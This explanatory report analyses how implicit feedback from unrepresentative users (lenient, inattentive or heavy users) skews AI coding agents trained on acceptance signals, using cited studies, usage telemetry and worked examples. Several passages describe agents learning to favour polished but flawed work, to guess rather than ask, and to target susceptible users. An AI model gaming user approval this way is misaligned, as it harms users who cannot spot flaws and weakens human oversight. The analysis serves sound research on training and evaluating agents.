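# How feedback from unrepresentative users skews AI agents trained on implicit signals

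## What implicit signals are and whose behaviour they record

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, editing code, running commands or drafting documents. Companies that sell agents improve them partly by using *implicit signals*, which are user actions recorded during normal use and treated as judgements of the agent's work. For example, a company can count it in the agent's favour when a user keeps an edit, and against the agent when the user stops the run or reverses the edit.

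Implicit signals are cheap to collect, plentiful, and drawn from real work, but they come only from the people who happen to use the product. Those people may not resemble the *target population*, which is the users, or the standard of judgement, that a company wants its agent to serve. If many of the people using the product fail to notice mistakes, training on their reactions could produce an agent that is good at pleasing such users.

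### One session and what it logs

In a hypothetical but ordinary session, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a billing program. The agent asks permission to run the tests, and the developer clicks yes. It edits one file, and the developer leaves the edit alone. Then it starts rewriting a second, unrelated file, so the developer presses a key to stop it and explains that the problem is in the rounding and that skipping the test doesn't count as a fix. The agent repairs the rounding but commits the change to the project's history before anyone has looked at it. The developer reverses the commit and asks for another try. That fails too, and the developer closes the window.

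*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) includes skipped tests and early commits among its examples of what users object to in coding agents. A *turn* is one user message plus everything the agent does in response, so the session has three turns. The developer interrupted one of them, so the *interruption rate* is one in three.

| Event | Usual reading | What training can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a command | The action was fine | A reward for proposing it |
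| Edit kept | The edit was good | A reward, or an example to imitate |
| Interruption | The agent was going wrong | A penalty for the steps before the stop |
| Correction | The agent misunderstood | A penalty, or a pair of bad and improved attempts |
| Undo | The work was bad | A penalty, or removal from the examples |
| Abandonment | None, unless someone infers failure | Often nothing |

Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, its desktop agent, lists five types of exported event: user prompts, tool results, permission decisions, requests to the model, and errors from those requests. None of them records whether the user read the work or gave up on it. Each permission decision is labelled "accept" or "reject", with a source that shows whether it came from a one-time click, a standing permission or a setting. If the training pipeline keeps the source, an analyst can tell approvals the user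 clicked from automatic ones.

The usual readings of implicit signals are often wrong, too. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code, by cause. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. But in 7% users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Roughly a fifth of the interruptions were therefore not complaints about the work.

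Most complaints arrive as ordinary messages. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers and sorted the users' pushback into corrections, rejections (such as asking the agent to undo something) and failure reports. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. Scoring these messages requires deciding how much each one counts. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays similar sessions, gives an explicit correction full weight and a nudge less weight.

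User corrections carry real information, although some researchers have argued that this kind of feedback is too noisy to train on. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. These figures are imprecise because the automatic grader agreed only weakly with human checkers on the real conversations. The filtering step may be more relevant here, since a model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints would hold for everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were more specific to one person, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been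 vegan.

### From a click to a new model

The simplest use of the log is *accept-only fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate the outputs that users accepted. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) describes an early case in code completion, where the developers trained on sessions that ended with the user selecting a suggestion and treated that suggestion as the right answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar method for Meta's conversational models. The engineers trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, and used those predictions to choose which generated replies to fine-tune on.

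In reinforcement learning, the model produces trial answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scores well. Users can't score millions of trial answers, so engineers first train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how users would react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Adding a heart is more deliberate than keeping an edit, though they class it as implicit. They labelled a reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share of hearts to a tenth of their million training examples. The main model then wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring answer was used to update the main model. The training also used separate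 scores for helpfulness and safety, based on the judgements of expert annotators.

In that scheme, someone who loved a reply but never uses emojis produces a 0, just like someone who hated it. A measure based on kept edits, such as the one Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report for Cursor's coding model in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, treats silence as approval instead, because an edit that nobody looked at stays in the file and counts as a success. In both cases, the silent users' opinions are unknown.

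For code suggestions, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) writes the step from click to reward as a formula. If an accept means that the programmer prefers the suggestion to no suggestion, then the reward to estimate is

$$P(A = \text{accept} \mid X, S),$$

the probability of acceptance given the context $X$ and the suggestion $S$. In one experiment there, the model saw only the prompt and the suggestion, with no information about the session. Its estimate is an average over whoever was typing.

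That average is closely related to the *acceptance rate*, the share of an agent's suggestions or edits that users accept. Companies have known for years that the acceptance rate is a poor target on its own. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), an early evaluation of GitHub Copilot, points out that splitting each suggestion in half would turn one acceptance into two without adding many rejections. GitHub's *The road to better completions* concedes that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, and that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters remain in the code, which is one measure of *survival*, or whether the agent's code is still there later.

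Before release, a company usually runs an A/B test, sending some real requests to the new model and the rest to the old one, then comparing users' reactions. GitHub does this with a small percentage of requests for its edit suggestions, tracking how often users accept or hide them and how long they wait. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but it doesn't make either group resemble the target population. If inattentive users supplied the training signal, equally inattentive users will evaluate the new model.

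### Who is in the sample

Company policy first determines whose behaviour is recorded. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on interaction data from individual Copilot plans unless the user opts out, but not on data from business and enterprise customers. heise online's *Only with opt-out* notes that students and teachers with free Pro accounts are also excluded. Before that, GitHub had used data from Microsoft employees. It expects the change to improve its models "for all users", which assumes that hobbyists and freelancers react to code much as a bank's engineers do. Opt-in schemes select a different group of users. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* describes an edit model that learned only from people who had chosen to share their data.

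Within those boundaries, the usual practice is to add all users' signals together and count each event equally. The result, called the *pooled signal*, can misrepresent the target population in four ways, which people often conflate.

A *heavy user* sends far more signals than the typical user, whatever their skill. One person who generates 200 events a day outweighs ten people who generate five each by four to one. A user's weight also depends on whether prompts or actions are counted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a prompt from an expert typically set off about 12 actions by Claude Code, against five for a beginner. If the user has to click to approve each action, the expert's prompt produces more than twice as many approvals.

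How much users know is separate from how often they use the tool, and "novice" can mean someone new to the tool, to programming or to the task. Anthropic's study rates expertise in the task. By that measure, a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language is a beginner, though they may well be a heavy user of the tool. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce is an expert, even if they open the tool only once a month.

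A *low-scrutiny user* accepts work with little checking, whatever their skill. An expert can become one after forty approvals in an afternoon, and a beginner may read every line. Experienced Claude Code users are more likely to use *auto-approve*, a setting that lets the agent act without asking at each step, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them are presumably watching the run instead of the prompts, so using auto-approve doesn't prove inattention.

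Finally, some users leave no usable signal. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a model to annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation. The 79% figure falls to 50% for conversations with more than one turn, which are a better comparison for coding agents. Anthropic found that when Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, novices at the task abandoned 19% of them with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A dataset can also miss abandoned sessions entirely. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues captured have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned, never recorded and scored zero, the true mean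 would be 58.6.

### Leniency and discernment

Two properties of a user decide what their acceptances are worth. *Leniency* is how readily they accept any output, whatever its quality. *Discernment* is how much more often they accept correct work than flawed work. If a user accepts correct work with probability $a$ and flawed work with probability $b$, discernment is $a - b$, and when a share $q$ of the agent's work is correct, the log will show an acceptance rate of

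$$qa + (1-q)b = b + q(a-b).$$

Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time. Ann accepts 95% of correct work and 90% of flawed work, so her overall acceptance rate is 93.5%. Ben accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of flawed work, so his is 69%. If the agent improves until it is right 80% of the time, Ben's rate rises by seven percentage points and Ann's by half a point. Ann appears more satisfied throughout, but her clicks barely reflect the agent's improvement. Strictness alone would not make a user's clicks more informative, because a user who rejects half of all work at random has low leniency but no discernment.

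Leniency seems to be partly a personal trait. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 logged suggestions at a large technology company and found that a developer's past acceptance ratio was among the best predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion. Stable leniency would produce this pattern, but so would working on projects that happen to suit the tool.

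How much an approval reveals about a user's judgement also depends on what the agent is asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of those prompts concern harmless commands, so the 97% could reflect sound judgement. To test this, the company had a research vendor slip one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Testers in a sandbox have little of their own to lose, so they may have been laxer than developers at work. Still, they approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, which is worryingly close to the 97% approval rate for all prompts, and the decline suggests that the same person can go from some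 discernment to almost none within a session.

These clicks are now disappearing. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, with a classifier checking actions instead of the user. Training on implicit signals must therefore rely more on corrections, interruptions and how much of the agent's code survives, but these make it just as hard to tell lenient users from discerning ones. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% where human and agent shared the writing. They leave open whether the agent's work was better or users checked it less closely.

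### The claim in four links

The worry about unrepresentative feedback is really a chain of claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Signals are unevenly spread, so that some kinds of user supply a larger share of the events than they make up of the target population.
2. Groups of users react differently to the same work. Without this, uneven volume is harmless, since a heavy user who judges like everybody else merely repeats the common view.
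3. Training passes the difference on to the agent. Other rewards, such as the helpfulness score at Meta, and checks before release stand between the clicks and the new model, and they might absorb it.
4. Statistical corrections can undo the skew. A company might give some users' events more weight, or divide users into *strata*, groups that it treats separately in analysis or training, such as people new to the tool. Either method needs logs that reveal who belongs where, and neither can recover the opinion of someone who closed the window and never came back.

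## Theory: what an agent learns from pooled acceptance

Some users produce more signals than others, and groups of users may react differently to the same work. The effect of training an agent on the pooled signal can then be predicted with fairly simple algebra, at least in an idealised case where training reaches the exact optimum. The effect depends on how the users differ. Heavy users who prefer flawed work can turn the agent towards it. Users who accept everything mostly weaken the signal, unless the agent is deciding whether to act at all.

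### The pooled objective

Take one kind of task, for which the agent can produce various outputs $y$. User $i$ sends $n_i$ signals while the company is collecting data, and accepts output $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$. If every event counts equally, an agent trained to maximise acceptance is maximising

$$J(y)=\sum_i n_i\,p_i(y).$$

Correctness enters this sum only through users' reactions, so it helps to split those up:

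$$p_i(y)=\ell_i+c_i\,C(y)+s_i\,S(y).$$

Here $C(y)$ is 1 if the work is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $S(y)$ is 1 if the work looks polished and 0 if it looks plain. The user's leniency is $\ell_i$, their weight on correctness is $c_i$, and their weight on appearance is $s_i$. If the agent's flawed work is also its most polished, the user's discernment is $c_i-s_i$, which can be negative.

People put weight on an answer's appearance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that a judge model told to prefer longer answers agrees with 57.1% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some voters there may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

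To see which of two outputs wins, subtract one total from the other:

$$J(y)-J(y')=\sum_i n_i\,[\,p_i(y)-p_i(y')\,].$$

A user's leniency cancels when the two outputs are compared, because it adds the same amount to their acceptance of each. The user's influence on the agent is therefore their volume $n_i$ times their sensitivity, which is how much their acceptance changes between the two outputs.

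Inattention lowers a user's sensitivity. If a user checks only a share $d_i$ of edits and keeps the rest without reading them, then $p_i(y)=(1-d_i)+d_i\,g_i(y)$, where $g_i(y)$ is the chance that they approve the edit after checking it. Someone who checks one edit in ten but sends five times as many signals as a colleague who checks every edit therefore has half the colleague's influence, if their judgement is equally good.

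For signals that take some effort, such as copying an answer, inattention lowers the count instead of raising it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write such a signal as $Y=Y^*\cdot T$, where $Y^*$ is whether the user liked the answer and $T$ is whether they act on answers they like. Like a missing heart at Meta, a missing copy could mean dislike or passivity, so their method estimates both the probability that the user liked the answer and the probability that they would act on it if they did. They prove that the method is unbiased if those estimates are right. That condition is hard to meet because records of copying reveal only the product of the two probabilities, and separating them takes further assumptions.

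The additive formula for $p_i(y)$ is also a simplification. Acceptance can't exceed 100%, so a common alternative puts the same terms inside a logistic curve, which flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose two users give correctness the same weight, one unit on the logistic scale. One has a 50% chance of accepting flawed work, and the other has a 95% chance. Correctness raises the stricter user's acceptance by 23 percentage points and the lenient user's by only 3.

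Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive a similar weighting for reward models trained on comparisons between two outputs. They assume that preferences are linear in the outputs' features and that differences in features are normally distributed. The standard method then recovers a weighted average of users' preferences that gives little weight to users whose choices are nearly certain, even those with good reasons to be certain. In one of their examples, 70% of users prefer an option by one unit and 30% dislike it by $M$ units, and the standard method picks the option no matter how large $M$ is. Their claim that users with the strongest preferences are ignored altogether in the limit seems too strong. Under their assumptions, a user's weight shrinks only about as fast as the user's preference grows, so the user's influence levels off.

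### Heavy users who prefer flawed work

In an invented example, the agent can deliver work that is correct but plain, or flawed but polished. Experts and novices in the task both accept the correct work 60% of the time. Experts accept the flawed work 20% of the time, but novices accept it 75% of the time because it looks better and they can't see the flaw. Novices are 40% of users, and each sends five times as many signals as an expert.

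| | Share of users | Share of signals | Accept correct, plain work | Accept flawed, polished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 23% | 60% | 20% |
| Novices | 40% | 77% | 60% | 75% |
| Pooled signal | | | 60% | 62% |
| Each user counted once | | | 60% | 42% |

Flawed work scores higher than correct work on the pooled signal, but would score much lower if each user counted once. In a group of 100 users, the 60 experts contribute 60 × 40 = 2,400 in favour of correct work. The 40 novices are five times as active, and contribute 40 × 5 × 15 = 3,000 in favour of flawed work. The totals would be equal if each novice sent four signals for every one from an expert. If novices sent three, correct work would score higher despite their preference for polish.

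An agent that purely maximised the reward would deliver flawed work every time on the strength of a two-point lead. In practice, engineers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal result of such training is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model produces both kinds of work equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the flawed share rises from 50% to 56%. If $\beta$ is 0.01, it rises to 91%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the general point that errors which look minor in the reward can become large once training optimises against it.

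*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured this kind of amplification. They signed each answer in a preference dataset with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, then simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. Given two equally good answers, the average annotator would pick the one with the favoured name about 73% of the time. They trained a language model on the votes with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The model's use of favoured names rose from 50% to 96%. They also prove that a bias shared by all the annotators can't be detected from votes alone, since the votes would look the same if the favoured name really made answers better.

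### Users who accept everything

If we replace the novices with users who accept 95% of work, whether or not it is correct, pooled acceptance becomes 87% for correct work and 78% for flawed work. The margin is now 9 points, compared with 40 for the experts alone. But because the new users' sensitivity is zero, correct work would keep the higher acceptance rate however many signals they sent, so a method that simply maximises reward would still favour it.

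Dilution still slows learning. Telling an 87% acceptance rate from a 78% one takes about 13 times as many events as telling 60% from 20%, and including the lenient users yields only about four times as many. If the company could identify those users, it would learn sooner which work is better by deleting all their feedback. The smaller margin is also weaker relative to the drift penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training on the experts alone would cut flawed work from half of the output to 2%, while including the lenient users would cut it only to 28%, unless the engineers rescaled the reward to compensate.

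Accept-only fine-tuning does worse because it trains the agent to imitate all accepted work, not to produce the work users accept most often. If the agent initially produces sound and flawed work equally often, 47% of the examples accepted by the pooled users are flawed, compared with 25% if only experts supply them. Imitating the pooled examples therefore reduces the agent's share of flawed work only from 50% to 47%.

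Repeated retraining helps, but slowly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when developers keep retraining a model on the outputs users picked from a set of $K$ candidates. When $K$ is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(y)}$, up to a constant, so $t$ rounds have the same effect as reward-maximising training with a drift penalty of $\beta=1/t$. They prove that the average reward keeps rising until the model produces only the highest-reward outputs it could produce at the start.

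The result is similar when users accept or reject one output at a time. Each round multiplies the odds of flawed work by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. With experts alone, that ratio is one third, and the share of flawed work falls to 25% in one round. Including the users who accept everything raises the ratio to 0.89, so the same reduction takes about ten rounds. With the novices who like polish, the ratio is 1.04, and the share of flawed work rises to 59% after ten rounds.

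Ferbach and colleagues assume that the model can reproduce any mix of outputs exactly and that users' tastes stay fixed. They also show that mixing in original data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption of fixed tastes and lists drifting preferences and a collapse in diversity as the risks when users and model change together. For instance, novices who get used to polished work might come to expect it, which would raise the 1.04.

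### Acting, asking or staying silent

Users' leniency cancels out when the agent is choosing between two outputs that they will accept or reject. It still affects the choice between producing an output and doing nothing, because a lenient user can't accept an output that the agent never produced.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the choice with a simplified reward for Cursor's code-completion model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

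$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model should show it only when $p$ is above 25%.

In the example, experts accept a polished but certainly flawed suggestion 20% of the time, so showing it to them gives an average reward of -0.05 and the model should stay silent. A lenient user, who accepts 95% of suggestions regardless of quality, gives it an average reward of 0.70. Once lenient users supply 7% of the signals, showing certainly flawed work has a higher average reward than staying silent. The company could raise the threshold, but if lenient users sent 77% of the signals, the threshold would have to be between 78% and 87% to block flawed work and let correct work through, and that range would move whenever the mix of users changed.

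Real users aren't necessarily that lenient. Jackson and colleagues report that the model Cursor trained with a more complicated version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Evidently, enough users rejected bad suggestions that the model learned to withhold some. Without a penalty for rejection, the reward would never favor withholding a suggestion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in benchmarks that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, where some guess always scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty.

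Low sensitivity also discourages the agent from asking questions. Suppose a clarifying question would raise the chance of correct work from 60% to 90%, but would lower acceptance by five points because some users lose patience. Among experts, the better work adds 12 points (40 × 0.3), which more than offsets the loss. In the pool that includes the accept-everything users, it adds less than 3 points, so the agent gets higher acceptance by guessing.

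In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) survey agents that offer help unprompted, and treat silence, asking, assisting and acting as options in a single decision. They warn that rewarding visible acceptance favours moments when help is easy to accept, and may lead agents to overlook people who would have benefited. An agent that stays silent also never finds out whether the user needed help, so the log can't be used to correct a wrong decision to stay silent.

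Some designs try to separate usefulness from acceptance. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) proposes that a coding agent should interrupt a developer only when the expected benefit to that developer outweighs the disruption. *PRISM* (2026) estimates the chance that a user needs help separately from the chance that they will accept it, and uses both to decide whether to intervene. Either design would guard against leniency only if the estimate of need or benefit came from something other than acceptance.

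### Comparisons and hidden context

Companies can also turn logs into comparisons, for example by pairing a rejected attempt with the version the user later accepted. A reward model trained on comparisons combines users' preferences in a less obvious way than one that predicts acceptance.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. If the reward model sees only the request and the output, then the user's skill, patience and identity are all hidden context. The standard method assumes that each output $a$ has a single utility $u(a)$ and that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

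$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}.$$

If utility really depends on who is judging, the method still has to give each output one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, named after an old voting rule:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of possible outputs and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$. In other words, an output's rank depends on how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

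Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each output, averaged over its opponents, equals the output's win rate in the data. Raising an output's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the outputs in the same order as their actual win rates.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of the feedback comes from experts, who rank a correct answer first, a polished but flawed answer second, and a sloppier version of the flawed answer third. The other 40% comes from novices, who rank the polished answer first, the sloppier version second, and the correct answer third. If only the correct and polished answers are compared, the correct one wins by 60% to 40%. Adding the sloppier version, which nobody ranks first, makes the polished answer the winner. It now beats a randomly chosen opponent 70% of the time,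 while the correct answer does so 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer.

The rule also ignores how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. So it learns to leave the grants out, which slightly pleases the majority but seriously harms the students who need them. Likewise, when an expert notices that a script will delete a client's records, their objection counts as one lost comparison.

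Hidden context does not distort the ranking if individual deviations from the average utility are independent across outputs and have the same distribution for each one. Novices who like polish break that condition, because their deviations favour one kind of work. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons alone. But Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each person, instead of one, are enough to identify the mix of user types under certain conditions. A company that records which user sent each signal can therefore learn more than it could from anonymous events.

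The Borda result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. Product logs contain only outputs the agent wrote for users who reacted to them. Real reward models also have to generalise, and Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that some restricted ones can rank two outputs in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right order. The theorem is therefore best read as describing a tendency of reward models.

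As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without including those labels in the model's input. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Scoring each answer by the low end of its spread reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Applied to an agent, the method should flag polished but flawed work that experts reject and novices accept, but it can't flag flaws that everybody missed.

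### When the agent can tell users apart

The calculations so far assume that everyone who makes the same request gets the same work. For that case, Ferrara and colleagues prove that a model that never observes who is judging can learn the bias that judges share, but not how individual judges differ from it.

In the example with novices who like polish, an agent that can recognise its users can raise pooled acceptance from 62% to 72% by giving correct work to the experts and flawed work to the novices. Training on acceptance would therefore reward the agent for telling the two groups apart. In training experiments, Williams and colleagues saw models learn to target susceptible users in this way.

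When the agent treats experts and novices separately, experts get correct work and novices get flawed work, however few signals each group sends. This limits what reweighting can do. Giving each novice's events a fifth of the weight leads the agent to produce correct work if it treats everybody alike. It doesn't help if the agent treats novices separately, because they still accept flawed work more often than correct work, 75% to 60%.

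Flawed work earns the agent more reward on average whenever the weighted chance that the user is a novice exceeds 73%, so the agent doesn't need to be sure. If each user counts once, that chance starts at 40%, and any clue more than four times as common among novices as among experts raises it above 73%. Asking what a stack trace is might well be such a clue.

Users who accept everything give the agent no reason to either prefer or avoid flawed work. If training also rewards speed or low cost, even slightly, the agent will learn to give these users whatever is fastest or cheapest to produce.

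How far an agent can exploit any of this depends on where its reward comes from. If users' reactions feed directly into training, as at Cursor, any clue in the agent's input can help. If the reactions pass through a reward model first, only clues that are also in the reward model's input, such as the wording of the request, can help.

### Users who leave

Badly served users can stop using the product, and then they stop supplying data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this as a loop. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

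$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss that the current model $\theta^{(t)}$ causes the group, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that level of loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the developers retrain the model to minimise the average loss over whoever is left.

Even a fair starting point can be unstable. In one of their examples, a model must pick a single number for two equally large groups, one of which wants −1 and the other 1. Zero serves both equally well. But if users leave at a rate that depends on the squared error, a small imbalance shifts the model towards the larger group, which makes more of the smaller group leave. This repeats until the model serves only one group.

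Suppose the agent gives the invented experts and novices flawed but polished work, users stay for the next round with a probability equal to their acceptance rate, and nobody new arrives. The experts fall from 60% of users to 29% after one round and 10% after two. By then flawed work has the higher acceptance rate, 70% to 60%, even if each user counts once, so a company that starts counting users equally at that point is too late. In practice, newcomers would slow the decline, and so might experts who have to use the tool their employer bought.

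Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains the model for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the average one. It ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it. Developers need a lower bound on the size of the smallest group, but they don't need to know who belongs to which group. The method then guarantees an upper limit on every group's average loss.

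They tested it with 1,000 crowdworkers, who copied out tweets using different autocomplete systems. Some workers got tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect in the simulation, and others got tweets in standard American English. All said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. When the researchers fed these answers into the loop, robust training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but served the majority slightly less well. The experiment supports the link between worse service and a stated wish to leave, but nobody left a live product, and the rest of the feedback loop was simulated.

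Later theory treats departures as one case of *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data it then learns from. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) covers groups whose tastes stay the same while their share of the users changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can also go wrong when outcomes are visible only for the cases the model accepted. An agent that learns only about the suggestions it chose to show has much the same problem.

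Robust training is harder to apply to clicks. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can be loose when each example is simply right or wrong, as it is with accept-or-reject signals. Every rejection has the same loss, so the worst plausible mix is the one with more rejections, and the method still chooses the output with the lowest pooled rejection rate, which in the invented example is the flawed work. It would choose correct work if the company first calculated each user's rejection rate, because the experts would then stand out as a group that rejects 80% of what it gets.

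Even then, robust training protects the people who object. Novices who can't see a flaw appear well served, and nothing in the method pushes the agent to fix it for them unless experts reject the same work. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that noisy or malicious data can look like a badly served minority. A user who rejects everything would seem to be the worst served, whatever the agent did.

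## Usage records: who sends the signals and how their reactions differ

Usage records can test the first two links of the claim, that some kinds of user send more than their share of the signals and that groups of users react differently. A minority of users produces most of the activity, and in the largest dataset that minority doesn't look inexperienced. Acceptance also varies with experience, though by less, and the direction depends on the tool. Less experienced developers accepted more from code completion, whereas more experienced ones accept more from agents.

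### Who sends the most signals

In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a week of June 2026 telemetry from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, covering 3.2 million users and 95.1 million turns. The median user sent 11 turns that week, and the user at the 90th percentile sent 74. The average was about 30, because a few people sent hundreds. Nobody in the less active half sent more than 11 turns, so that half supplied at most 19% of the total. The most active tenth must have supplied at least a quarter, and probably far more.

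Liu and colleagues also sorted users into five types by what the agent did for them in a typical turn, and reported medians for each type. Multiplying those medians by each type's share of users gives a rough idea of who supplies the signals. A tool call here is one action by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command.

| Type of user | Share of users | Median turns in the week | Median tool calls per turn | Estimated share of turns | Estimated share of tool calls |
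|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 41.7% | 6 | 4.8 | 13% | 10% |
| Coders | 30.4% | 50 | 6.2 | 79% | 78% |
| Terminal users | 11.0% | 7 | 4.0 | 4% | 3% |
| Deep-loop users | 9.2% | 6 | 20.0 | 3% | 9% |
| Chat-only users | 7.6% | 2 | 0 | 1% | 0% |

On this estimate, "coders" are 30% of users but supply roughly 80% of the turns. The estimate is rough because medians don't reflect how many turns the busiest people in each group take. The medians imply an average of 19 turns per user, but the real average was about 30, so about a third of all turns are missing from the calculation. Coders' share would be 87% if they supplied all the missing turns and 51% if they supplied none, which is still well above their share of users.

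Coders don't appear to be new to programming or to the tool. They have the agent read code, change it and then check the change with a build or a test, as a working developer would. But the telemetry doesn't measure skill, and a beginner who asked the agent to build an entire app might trigger the same mix of actions. The user types also partly reflect how much people use the agent, since someone who sends two turns in a week can hardly show a balanced mix of actions.

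These shares change with the signal a company chooses. Readers mostly ask the agent to find or explain things, so they have few edits to keep or undo, and a reward based on kept edits would give coders even more weight than they have in the table. Deep-loop users start long autonomous runs, so they would count for about three times as much in a log of the agent's actions as in a log of users' messages.

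Open-source projects give a different picture of who the heavy users are. For *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) collected 28,769 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) that involved one of four coding agents. To study people whose experience predated agents, they excluded every developer who hadn't opened a pull request before January 2025. This removed 28% of the 2,856 developers but 55% of the pull requests. The excluded developers had sent about 20 each, compared with about six for those who remained.

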